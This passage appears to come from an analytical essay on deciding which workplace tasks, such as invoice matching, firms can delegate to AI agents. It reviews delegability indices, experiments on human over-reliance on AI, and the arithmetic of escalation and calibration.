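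A firm that depends on people to catch an agent's errors does need it. In the earlier example of a $1 check that caught nine in ten of an agent's errors, delegating is worthwhile only while the check catches at least 65%. The catch rate could drop below that if clerks gradually forget what a wrong invoice looks like. The firm should then take the work back, even though the agent is as accurate as ever, but the clerks may no longer be able to do it.

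The firm might not detect the decline from its figures either. Clerks who catch fewer errors report fewer, and if the same clerks check the random samples, the estimate of silent errors will fall as well. Having clerks process 2% of ordinary invoices by hand would keep them in practice. At $8 of a clerk's time per invoice, this would add about 16 cents to the average cost.

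## Ratings of tasks made from their descriptions

Watching clerks takes months, and exception records exist only for work that a firm has already automated. Researchers who want to cover the whole economy therefore usually judge what AI could do from short descriptions of tasks. Most of the descriptions come from O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It links occupations to the tasks people do in them and includes survey data from workers about how they do the work (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed?*). The version researchers used in 2026 has 18,796 task statements, most of them a sentence long, for 923 occupations.

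### From exposure to delegation

In 2017 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They labelled 70 occupations by hand and used a statistical model to extend the labels to the rest. Later researchers got much lower estimates when they accounted for the variety of tasks within an occupation, and many now rate tasks instead of occupations. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues had human annotators and GPT-4 rate a task as "exposed" if a language model, alone or with additional software, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering its quality. Economists were still using these ratings in 2026.

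A task can be highly exposed to AI even if a person must remain responsible for it. For example, a model can speed up a radiology report that a radiologist still has to sign. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) therefore introduces the Agent Delegability Index, which rates on a four-level scale how much of a task a person could hand over to the agents available in October 2026.

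| Level | What the agent can do | Share of task statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No meaningful role | Nothing substantial | 25.9% |
| 1. Augmentation | Help at each step while a person produces the output | 24.1% |
| 2. Partial delegation | Complete substantial steps alone, but a person must do an essential step or review the work | 47.6% |
| 3. Full delegation | Complete the whole task to a competent worker's standard, given the goal and access | 2.4% |

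Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated every statement. For each one, they received the definitions, the occupation's title and the statement. They also marked which of four barriers applied: a need for physical presence, a need for someone to be accountable, a need for personal trust, and a lack of access to the necessary systems or data.

Clerical work has the largest fully delegable share of any major group. Among accounting associate professionals, 35.5% of the work is fully delegable, weighted by task importance and frequency, and all of it is at least partly delegable. The models rated only 10.8% of clerical work as needing accountability, compared with 44.8% of professional work. The index therefore gives its highest delegability ratings to the kind of office work in which Suchman and Wenger found so much unwritten judgment.

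A firm can learn little from the 47.6% at level 2, because that level includes both agents whose work needs only a glance and agents whose work someone must largely correct. In the inequality for safe delegation, the two differ in the cost of checking and the chance of catching an error, and these differences can determine whether the firm should use the agent at all.

The barriers may be more useful. The models marked access as a barrier in 64% to 74% of the work in the four office groups. A firm can often remove that barrier, for example by connecting the agent to the warehouse system, but it can't waive a legal requirement for a signature.

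### How closely the raters agree

Sonnet and Haiku chose different levels for 32.5% of the statements. With only two raters, any disagreement is a tied vote, and the index settles it by taking the lower level. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño summarise the agreement with a statistic called kappa, which was 0.77. The version they use is

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two ratings) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

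The gap expected by chance is the gap we would see if we shuffled one rater's answers among the tasks. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no better than the shuffled answers do. Because the formula squares the gaps, a difference of two levels counts four times as much as a difference of one.

Suppose two raters both use the four levels in the proportions in the table. Shuffling their ratings among the tasks would give an average squared gap of about 1.52. If the raters differ by one level on 32.5% of the tasks and agree on the rest, the actual average is 0.325, and kappa is 1 − 0.325/1.52, or about 0.79. Raters can therefore have a high kappa while disagreeing on about a third of the tasks.

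Kappa is also a poor guide to whether raters agree on which tasks an agent can do alone. Suppose one rater puts 2.4% of tasks at full delegation, another puts all of those at partial delegation, and they agree on everything else. Their kappa is 0.98, even though they disagree about every task the first rater would fully delegate.

A human check of the index had a similar result. A group led by Jiménez Londoño, with help from students, rated 300 of the statements without seeing the models' answers. Their ratings agreed with the models' combined rating at a kappa of 0.85. But the group judged 50 of the 300 tasks fully delegable, and the models rated 42 of those only partially delegable. The disagreement was almost entirely about whether a person still had to check the agent's work. Depending on which ratings are right, a firm could delegate too much by following the people or too little by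 following the models.

This check was weaker than the one Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had planned, in which three people would each have rated 1,500 tasks. The group also didn't record who rated which task, so nobody can calculate how closely the raters agreed.

The ratings depend heavily on which model makes them and how the prompt describes that model. Sonnet judged 35.3% of work, weighted by world employment, to be at least partly delegable. Haiku's figure was 51.4%. In a separate test on 1,500 statements, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño changed the background instructions to tell the models that they were coding agents with tools. The share that Sonnet judged at least partly delegable rose from 37.6% to 56.8%. Its ratings under the two sets of instructions agreed at a kappa of only 0.60, compared with 0.97 when it rated tasks twice under identical instructions, so random variation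 can't explain the change. A manager who asks a chatbot which tasks to hand over might get a much longer list if the chatbot's instructions describe it as an agent.

### Why agreement doesn't show that the ratings are right

A rating is valid if it matches what happens when an agent does the work. Raters can agree and still be wrong, because they all read the same task statement and may all overlook the same exceptions. For example, given the statement "match supplier invoices with purchase orders", a model, a student and a second model will probably all rate the task as if each invoice's paperwork were in order. The statement doesn't cover how often a goods receipt is missing, and written procedures often leave out what clerks do when one is.

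Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had a third Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, rate the 1,500 statements with access to web search. It agreed with the combined rating at a kappa of 0.87. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but published accounts of how to match invoices mostly describe the ordinary case too, and models from one company may make the same errors.

Models can predict very well how people will rate a task. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, used models to score how much of each O*NET task consists of producing a first version, as opposed to judging whether it is correct. On 200 randomly chosen tasks, the scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four human coders. They also predicted the other coders' average better than any one coder did. This is evidence that a model can replace a panel of human coders, but the coders were also judging from the task statements.

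Agreement can be high mainly because many tasks are easy to rate. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks are manual and 60 are done at a desk. Two raters call every manual task unsafe to give an agent and every desk task safe, so their kappa is 1. But 20 of the desk tasks are unsafe because of exceptions that the descriptions leave out. The ratings are still right for 80 of the 100 tasks, and kappa between the ratings and the truth is a respectable 0.62. A finance department that has only desk tasks can't use these ratings to tell safe tasks from unsafe ones, because all its tasks are rated safe even though a third are unsafe.

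Real indices show signs of this problem. *The Delegation Divide* found a correlation of 0.93 between its occupation scores and those of Eloundou and colleagues. Before collecting the data, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had said that anything above 0.80 would mean their index added little to exposure. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.954 between Eloundou and colleagues' scores and the International Labour Organization's. Tasks that AI physically can't do could account for some of this agreement, because there are so many. For *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three models rated O*NET tasks under a scheme that screens out physically infeasible ones, and each gave 43% to 44% of the tasks a score of zero.

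Mouchel and colleagues compared the older index with data on which tasks people use Claude for. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen task with observed use had a higher exposure score than one without, counting ties as half. Random scores would give 0.5. The older index scored 0.766 across all tasks, but 0.543 among those it had already rated as feasible for AI. Their own index, which averages the ratings of seven models, did better on the feasible tasks, at 0.64 to 0.67. People may use Claude for tasks it does badly, so use doesn't establish success. Still, if an index barely separates the feasible tasks people use AI for from the others, a finance director probably can't rely on it to identify which ones are safe to delegate.

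Giving the raters more information can change their ratings considerably. Mouchel and colleagues ran their seven models with and without extra context: relevant news and research, six facts about working conditions in the occupation, and instructions to break each task into parts. The share of American workers in occupations with an exposure score above one half was 52.8% without the context and 29.9% with it. The context improved the match with Claude use across occupations, though not clearly across individual tasks. It did not include how often a particular firm's cases depart from the procedure.

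The totals also depend on how much credit to give tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software, which more data can't settle. Eloundou and colleagues give these tasks half credit. Under that rule, 36.2 million American workers are in occupations with a score above one half. Mouchel and colleagues calculate that, with the same task labels, the number would be 5.5 million with no credit and 74.1 million with full credit. A firm faces the same choice when it asks whether an agent can match invoices but nobody has yet connected the agent to the firm's purchasing system.

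### Comparing ratings with performance

The most direct way to check a rating is to have AI do the task. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, with 41 language models and 12,078 written examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks. People with experience of the work scored the answers from 1 to 9, and 60% of the answers got 7 or more, which meant that a manager would accept them without edits. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and current ones would presumably do better.

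Mertens and colleagues studied only tasks for which GPT-4 had estimated, from a description, that AI would cut the time needed by at least 10%. Their study therefore shows that AI often fell short on tasks rated as promising, but not how often it would have succeeded on the tasks they excluded. Saving a tenth of the time is also much easier than doing the task alone, so a high failure rate doesn't prove that GPT-4's estimates were wrong.

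Readers can compare the results with the delegability ratings for broad kinds of work, but the rows match only roughly because the two studies group occupations differently.

| Kind of work | Work that models judged at least partly delegable | AI answers usable without edits |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 81.8% | 56.0% |
| Clerical and office support | 78.3% | 63.9% |
| Machine operation and production | 18.4% | 67.9% |
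| Crafts and construction | 17.4% | 68.4% |

The order is reversed, mainly because Mertens and colleagues tested only tasks with a substantial written component. AI is suited to a builder's paperwork but not to building. Success on these written tasks varied fairly little, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The ratings may largely reflect whether work is physical, which a manager sorting office tasks already knows. Both studies did find clerical work more suitable than management for an agent working alone, since the models also judged more clerical work fully delegable.

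Even the 63.9% for office work doesn't measure how often an agent would succeed in a real office. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information in each prompt, so a model never had to phone the warehouse or discover that a receipt was missing from another system. The score also depends on the evaluator spotting mistakes, so an answer that looked right but would have caused an unnoticed error could count as a success.

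Nobody seems to have published a comparison of delegability ratings with measured agent performance on the same tasks. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) comes close. It uses 45,796 worker ratings from the same survey to test how well language models judge AI answers. But judging a finished answer is easier than predicting success from a task description. Each worker rating is linked to an O*NET task, so the same data could show whether workers accept more answers on tasks at level 3 of the delegability index than on tasks at level 2. If they don't, a firm would have little reason to trust the distinction between those levels. Even that comparison would cover only written answers, while the index is about agents that use tools.

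### Schemes for managers

Several organisations offer schemes for managers to rate their own firm's work. An advantage over rating O*NET statements is that a manager can find out details such as how often receipts go missing. Sebastian, Weill and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, sort decisions by ambiguity and risk. They developed the scheme at MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) from 30 interviews with executives at nine companies. Ambiguity depends on how clearly the data determine the answer. Risk covers how much harm a wrong decision does and how hard it is to reverse.

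| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate, with a person watching for patterns | Consequential: set limits, with people monitoring and handling exceptions |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: use AI to experiment, with people monitoring | Strategic: people lead and AI supports them |

Two managers could easily classify the task of paying supplier invoices differently, because the scheme doesn't specify whether to judge one invoice or all of them together. One manager considers a single $1,000 invoice and calls the decision routine, since the firm could probably recover a mistaken payment. The other considers the 10,000 invoices that arrive in a year. If 1% of them go wrong at $1,000 each, the firm loses $100,000, so she calls the decision consequential. Sebastian and colleagues class a financial reconciliation agent at One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications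 company, as consequential, which suggests that they would judge the invoices together.

A clerk who has spent years chasing receipts might disagree with both managers and rate the ambiguity as high. Invoices would then count as exploratory or strategic, though neither label seems to fit paying a bill. The clerk is thinking of unusual invoices and the managers of ordinary ones, so all three could be right about the cases they have in mind.

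In terms of the inequality for safe delegation, ambiguity helps predict how often the agent will be wrong, and risk corresponds to the loss from an error. The matrix doesn't separately account for the chance that someone catches the error, so a wrong price that a customer will complain about tomorrow could land in the same box as a duplicate payment that nobody will notice.

*Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, gives simpler advice, recommending that firms start with less critical tasks so that staff learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses. But managers may disagree about which tasks are less critical. A finance manager may think invoices are a good place to start because suppliers tolerate the occasional late payment, while the head of production may think they are a terrible one because an unpaid supplier can stop deliveries.

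Starting small limits the damage while staff learn, but what they learn may not carry over to other tasks. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, argues that success at one step of a workflow is weak evidence about the next because AI's abilities are uneven. He proposes a "delegation contract", an internal record of what an agent may do in a particular workflow and when it must stop. In his example, an agent that answers billing queries may at first only draft replies. Later it may send standard replies if the customer's records match and there are no triggers for human review, such as missing or contradictory records, signs of fraud or low confidence. Eventually it may close a narrow class of cases alone. Each increase in autonomy needs fresh evidence and a new authorisation.

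Under such a contract, an agent could pay fully matched invoices and pass any without a receipt to a clerk. This handles a mix of cases better than assigning the whole task to one category. Managers could still disagree about how large a price difference should count as a contradiction. They could also agree on every trigger and all miss the same problem. In the *TRACE* example, a rule about contradictory records would have helped only if someone had told the agent to check the supplier's record.

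None of these three schemes comes with evidence that it reduces sorting errors. Sebastian and colleagues report that One NZ's agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app, and that another agent cut the time needed to choose audiences for marketing campaigns by 60%. These results suggest that the agents are useful, but they don't show how often the agents were wrong or whether the company would have done worse if it had sorted tasks another way. One NZ also approved the material about itself. Holmström's billing example illustrates his argument and isn't a trial, and RAND's suggestion is general advice.

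To run a basic test itself, a firm could have two managers independently place the same 40 tasks in the matrix, which would show how much the result depends on who does the sorting. It could then run agents on past cases from all four boxes and compare their errors with those expected for each box. The firm would need to include tasks that both managers wanted to keep with people, because otherwise it could find tasks wrongly assigned to agents but not tasks wrongly kept from them.

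One NZ already does something like the second half of this test by introducing agents to small groups of customers and checking the results before expanding. Its marketing staff also review the audiences an agent selects before launching a campaign, even though the matrix classes that decision as routine.

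## Experiments on people deciding what to delegate

Managers who use a matrix to decide which tasks to delegate rarely find out whether they classified a task correctly. Researchers can test this kind of judgment by giving people tasks with known answers, letting them use an AI, and counting how often they rely on it when they shouldn't.

### Consultants and the brand case

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues reported a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They measured each consultant's skill beforehand, then randomly assigned people to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One task was to think up a new product and plan its launch. In another, consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment.

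*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) summarised the results when a journal published the study that March. On the product assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% better. On the brand case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompts. GPT-4 had processed the figures correctly but missed a crucial clue in the interview notes, and many consultants chose the wrong brand because they followed its answer.

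If each group had about 125 people on the brand case, the drop among AI users as a whole is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between the two AI groups is less certain, at just under two standard errors, so the introduction to prompts may have done no harm, but it almost certainly didn't help much.

A firm that had tried GPT-4 only on the product assignment would have had no warning of this, because consultants of all abilities improved on it, the weaker half by 31% and the stronger half by 11%. But the researchers chose the assignments, so the experiment can't show how often consultants meet a case like the brand one.

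OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, and a current model might well find the clue, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about today's AI. The finding about the consultants' behaviour may still apply, because a better model will make fewer mistakes but they may be just as well written. The consultants were skilled people doing familiar work, and they had no obvious sign that GPT-4 could handle one assignment and not the other.

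### Handing over the whole case

In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how 244 BCG consultants used GPT-4 on the brand case, analysing nearly 5,000 of the consultants' exchanges with it.

About 27% of the consultants handed the whole case to GPT-4, typically by pasting all the data into one or two prompts. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, 44% of this group accepted the output unchanged, and the rest made only superficial edits. So about 12% of all the consultants, or 29 people, sent a chief executive an unedited AI-written memo.

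Another 14% did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 narrow questions, such as how to calculate a market's growth rate. This group chose the right brand most often. The remaining 60% worked with GPT-4 throughout and often challenged it. Some asked it to check its own work, and its confident justification persuaded them to accept a wrong answer.

The consultants chose how to work, so the 34 or so who kept control may have been more accurate because they were better analysts rather than because they asked narrow questions. Researchers would have to assign people to ways of working at random to find out.

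In other workplaces, more people may hand over everything. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* quotes Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, as saying that the consultants were unusually diligent and knew researchers were studying them.

Candelon and colleagues advise companies to reserve full handover for truly routine tasks, which works only if workers can recognise them. A consultant who mistook the brand case for a routine spreadsheet exercise could have followed this advice and still recommended the wrong brand. Managers would also struggle to check who was following it, because someone who argues with the AI for an hour before accepting its draft can leave the same record of edits as someone who accepts it at once.

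### Guessing from one answer to the next

People often decide where to use an AI by generalising from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured this with a survey. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated the chance again. The survey collected 18,972 before-and-after estimates, using questions from 79 test subjects such as mathematics, law and moral reasoning.

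For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. Some of the changes they made were mistaken. For example, people who saw a model keep track of which football players had swapped positions became more confident that it could solve an almost identical puzzle. Meta's Llama-2 70B solved the first puzzle but failed the second.

Generalising in this way can make a stronger model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine a weak model that can do only arithmetic and a strong one that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user has 50 arithmetic questions and 25 on each kind of calculus. She sees that the weak model can't do calculus, so she uses it only for arithmetic and gets 50 right answers. She sees the strong model solve a hard calculus problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it all 100 questions. It gets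 75 right and 25 wrong. If each right answer saves her $8, the strong model leaves her worse off than the weak one whenever a wrong answer costs her more than $8.

To see whether real models have this problem, Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict people's estimates and compared its predictions with eight models' actual answers. Let b be a person's belief that a model will get a question right, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is

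yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

This score rewards people for trusting right answers and doubting wrong ones, and α is the weight on doubting wrong ones. People should use the model if b is at least α/(1 + α), so α is 1 for someone who needs a 50% chance of success and 99 for someone who needs a 99% chance. The table gives the average score as a share of the highest possible score.

| Model | User needs 50% | User needs 90% | User needs 99% |
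|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best for a user who needs a 50% chance of a correct answer and worst for one who needs 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are serious, because people become too confident in them.

The arithmetic example shows that a stronger model can do more harm, but the scores in the last column don't show that GPT-4 did. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model's wrong answers, so giving fewer wrong answers hardly improves GPT-4's score. Suppose Alpaca gets 60 questions in 100 wrong and GPT-4 gets 20 wrong, and people accept 61% of Alpaca's wrong answers and 62% of GPT-4's. They would accept about 37 wrong answers from Alpaca and 12 from GPT-4.

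Other experiments help explain why people generalise badly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people take an AI's failure at a task humans find easy as a strong sign that it is bad in general, and its success at a task humans find hard as a strong sign that it is good. A finance director might therefore give up on an agent that misreads a date, even though it handles most invoices well, or trust one with everything because it answered a difficult tax question.

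### Learning at half speed

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how well people learn from experience to correct a bad first guess about an AI assistant's accuracy. Each of the 240 participants got ten questions in each of three tasks. For every question, they either answered it themselves or let a simulated assistant answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time. The assistant was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning day trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures.

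Biswas and colleagues compared people's changes of mind with Bayes' rule, which gives the change that the evidence justifies. The right change depends on how firmly someone held the original belief. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues asked participants beforehand what they would believe after seeing one right answer or one wrong one. The correct change after answer number t is

(f − m) / (n₀ + t),

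where f is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the belief that Bayes' rule gives before that answer, and n₀ is the number of past answers that the starting belief is worth.

Suppose someone initially believes that the assistant is right 70% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. If the assistant gets the first question wrong, her belief should change by (0 − 0.70)/(10 + 1), or −6.4 percentage points, to 63.6%. On average, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but by only 0.52 times as much as they should have. In this example, that would be a drop of 3.3 points, to 66.7%.

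| | At the start | After one wrong answer | After ten answers, three of them right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 70% | 63.6% | 50% |
| Moving 0.52 times as far | 70% | 66.7% | 60% |

If she lets the assistant answer whenever she thinks it has at least a 55% chance of being right, she will still be using it after ten questions, though she would have stopped by then if she had updated by Bayes' rule. Her estimate will still be 30 points above the assistant's true success rate of 30%. Slow learning causes only 10 of those points. The other 20 would remain even with perfect updating, because her starting belief was wrong and she held it firmly.

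People who trusted automation more gave higher starting estimates, by about 8 points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale. People who knew more about AI were also more optimistic at the start, so a firm can't assume that the employees who know the most about AI will be the most careful about what to delegate.

People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Those who ended a task with a reliability estimate 10 points higher tended to start the next one 3 to 4 points higher. So someone who finished a picture task thinking the assistant was 90% reliable would tend to start trip planning with an estimate 15 to 20 points higher than someone who finished a grammar task thinking it was 40% reliable. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants had the same assistant throughout, and skill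 at one task is usually some evidence of skill at another.

Participants were more likely to let the assistant answer if they thought it was accurate, and less likely if they were confident in themselves.

Learning is probably harder in an office, where nobody shows a clerk the correct answer after each invoice. Suppose an agent handles 90 invoices in 100 correctly, and the clerk notices only two of the ten errors. Even if she learned perfectly from what she saw, she would conclude that the agent was 98% reliable, and more experience would only make her more confident in that figure.

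### Knowing your own limits

Someone who knows nothing about an AI can still delegate well by keeping the work she is sure she can do and handing over the rest. She loses nothing by handing over a question she would have got wrong anyway. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, tested whether people can delegate this way. Participants saw images of everyday objects and animals, and for each image they either chose one of ten labels, such as a breed of dog, or passed it to an AI without seeing the AI's answer.

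Suppose someone labels 70 of 100 images correctly on her own, and the AI gets 80% right whichever images it receives. If she knows exactly which 30 she would get wrong and hands those over, she and the AI will get 94 right. If her confidence is unrelated to her accuracy and she hands over 30 at random, they will get 73 right, which is worse than the 80 she would get by giving the AI everything.

In two main studies with 902 people, Fügener and colleagues found that people and AI together labelled images more accurately than the AI alone only when the AI decided which images to pass to people. This worked even if the people were poor at labelling images. When people decided what to pass to the AI, they delegated badly because they couldn't tell which images they would get wrong. They weren't reluctant to use the AI. When the researchers taught them to keep the images they were sure of, they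 followed the rule consistently but improved only slightly.

Labelling photographs is very different from accounting, and a clerk may know her limits better in work she has done for years. But Fügener and colleagues cite earlier research in which training barely improved people's knowledge of their own abilities, and experts could even be worse at this than beginners.

### Misjudging the AI and misjudging the task

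A manager can also mispredict an agent's error rate because she misunderstands the work. Suppose 5% of a firm's invoices have no goods receipt, and its agent gets half of those wrong and all the others right, for an error rate of 2.5%. Two managers each predict 0.5%, for different reasons.

| | Invoices without a receipt | Share of those the agent gets wrong | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
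| Manager who misjudges the task | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Manager who misjudges the agent | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Truth | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

The manager who misjudges the agent could correct her mistake by testing it on 100 invoices without receipts. This test wouldn't help the manager who misjudges the task, because she already knows how badly the agent handles such invoices. She needs to count how many the firm gets. A demonstration on ten randomly chosen invoices might not help either manager, since there is a 60% chance that all ten would have receipts.

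It is hard to tell whether the BCG consultants overestimated GPT-4 or didn't realise that the answer depended on the interview notes. Most of the consultants without AI found the right brand, so the notes weren't too hard to understand, but those with GPT-4 may have read them less closely.

People can also wrongly think a task needs a human. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research from 2019 with more than 1,400 people in online lab studies and more than 56,000 in online field studies. Consumers gave too little weight to algorithms' advice on tasks that seemed to be subjective or to need human judgment, even though algorithms often did those tasks better than people. A firm that keeps all judgment work with people could delegate too little for the same reason.

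People also tend to overestimate how much time delegation saves. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that people expected AI to save them an average of 68.5 seconds on a task, and that they overestimated the speedup in all four kinds of task, whether easy or difficult. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), in which 1,001 people completed tasks with or without AI, also found that people overestimate its benefits on simple tasks. Firms often start with simple tasks because the risk is low, but delegating them may save little time.

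### Whether training and feedback help

Training has done little to improve people's choices in these experiments. The introduction to prompts didn't help the BCG consultants with the brand case, and Fügener's participants gained only slightly from learning a good rule. Neither group was taught where the AI was likely to fail, which may be more useful to teach. In *Enhancing AI Use*, Taudien, Fügener and colleagues link the information people get about the system to how often and how well they delegate.

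Feedback looks more promising, since Biswas's participants moved in the right direction. But people may see results only for the option they chose, which can also keep cautious users from noticing when an AI improves. In *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, Raux (2024) proposed an experiment in which people assign about 60 maths problems to either a human or an AI and learn only whether the one they chose succeeded. His model predicts that people will use the AI for some problems where it does worse than a human and avoid it for others where it would do better.

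Katherine Kellogg, one of the researchers in the BCG study, told Walsh that companies should let new employees experiment with AI and give them feedback on the results. The advice is sensible, but the study didn't test it. A firm could test it by having half of its new managers predict how an agent would handle 50 old invoices, including difficult ones, and then showing them what it did, while the other half only read about the agent. If the first group made better predictions about another 50 invoices, the exercise would be worth repeating.

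### From volunteers to firms

Apart from the consultants, most participants in these experiments were volunteers doing short tasks for small payments. Vafa's participants typically spent 12 minutes on the survey and earned $2.50. The 420 participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) were psychology undergraduates. People might think harder if a mistake could lose their employer a supplier. But the consultants knew researchers were evaluating their work, and many still relied on GPT-4 and got the wrong answer.

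The experiments also test different decisions from the ones firms make. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that in most earlier research, the person remains the decision maker and the researchers choose the tasks. A firm that gives an agent its invoices makes one decision covering thousands of cases that nobody has chosen for it. Experiments in which people judge one question at a time can't show how well managers would estimate the share of difficult cases, and the field studies suggest this share is easy to misjudge.

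Firms also have audits, procedures and more than one manager, but the managers may all make the same mistake, as people who rate tasks from descriptions can. Given a pair of questions that changed people's estimates and a pair that didn't, Vafa's small language model ranked the two correctly 81% of the time. People therefore generalise in fairly predictable ways, so a committee could agree unanimously to give an agent work it can't do.

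Holmström argues that firms can make over-reliance worse. Employees who prepare a case may do less analysis because they expect someone to check it later, while those who receive it assume that someone has already checked it. He offers no measurements, but an experiment on people working alone couldn't detect this problem.

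## Tests of whether agents notice the cases they cannot handle

Instead of sorting its work in advance, a firm could give an agent the whole task and have it pass difficult cases to a person. Nobody would have to forecast how many invoices lack a receipt, because the agent would decide whether to carry on as it reached each one. The firm would, however, depend on the agent to recognise the cases it would get wrong. The image-labelling experiments by Fügener and colleagues give some reason for hope, since people and AI together beat the AI alone only when the AI chose which images to pass on.

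### When an agent should ask

Let c be the chance that the agent is right about a case, L the loss if it is wrong, and A the cost of asking a person. The agent should act alone only if the expected cost of an error is below the cost of asking:

(1 − c)L < A, or equivalently c > 1 − A/L.

If asking a clerk costs $8 of the clerk's time and a wrong payment costs $1,000, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 99.2% likely to be right. If a wrong payment costs $50, the threshold falls to 84%.

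To follow this rule, an agent must be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose an agent states 99.5% confidence about a group of invoices but gets only 97% of them right. It will pay them all, at an expected loss of $30 each, when asking would have cost $8 each. A firm can easily miss poor calibration when accuracy is this close to 100%. In 200 invoices, an agent that is right 99.5% of the time would make one error on average, and an agent that is right 98.5% of the time would make three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

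The agent also needs good discrimination, meaning it is more confident about the cases it gets right than about those it gets wrong. An agent that gets 90% of invoices right and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but under the rule it would ask about every invoice if an error cost $1,000 and about none if an error cost $50. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that good discrimination is useful even when calibration is poor. A firm can ignore the stated percentages and send a clerk the 20% of cases where the agent is least confident.

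### How many errors the agent has to catch

Suppose an agent would get 100 of 1,000 invoices wrong if it handled them all. It escalates 200 to a clerk, including 60 of the 100 it would have got wrong. It handles the other 800 alone and gets 40 wrong, so its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. To reach 1%, it could get only 8 of those 800 wrong, so the 200 it escalates would have to include 92 of the 100.

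The last column of the table compares the agent with a clerk who does all 1,000 invoices by hand at $8 each. The comparison assumes the clerk makes no mistakes, escalated invoices take her no longer than others, and the agent costs nothing to run.

| What the agent escalates | Errors in the invoices it handles alone | Error rate | Using the agent pays if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
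| Nothing | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | $80 |
| 200 invoices at random | 80 of 800 | 10% | $80 |
| 200 invoices, including 60 it would get wrong | 40 of 800 | 5% | $160 |
| 200 invoices, including 92 it would get wrong | 8 of 800 | 1% | $800 |

When a wrong payment costs $1,000, the firm should keep the work with the clerk even if the agent catches 92 of its 100 errors. The true limits are probably lower than those in the table, because escalated invoices tend to take longer to process, as Cabot Bank's exceptions did.

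Escalating more often doesn't necessarily make the remaining work safer. Suppose the agent's confidence gives no clue to which of the 800 invoices contain the 40 errors. If it escalates another 400, it will catch about 20 more errors, but the error rate in the last 400 will still be about 5%. To lower that rate, the agent needs better discrimination. Researchers often measure discrimination by how often a random success gets a higher score than a random failure, which is also how Mouchel and colleagues tested exposure scores. On this measure, the agent that catches 60 errors scores 0.72 and the one that catches 92 scores 0.90, while guessing would score 0.5.

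### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, an agent handles an airline's customer service, talking to simulated customers and issuing refunds or changing bookings. The researchers used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest. GAIA's 165 assignments are more open-ended and require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning over several steps.

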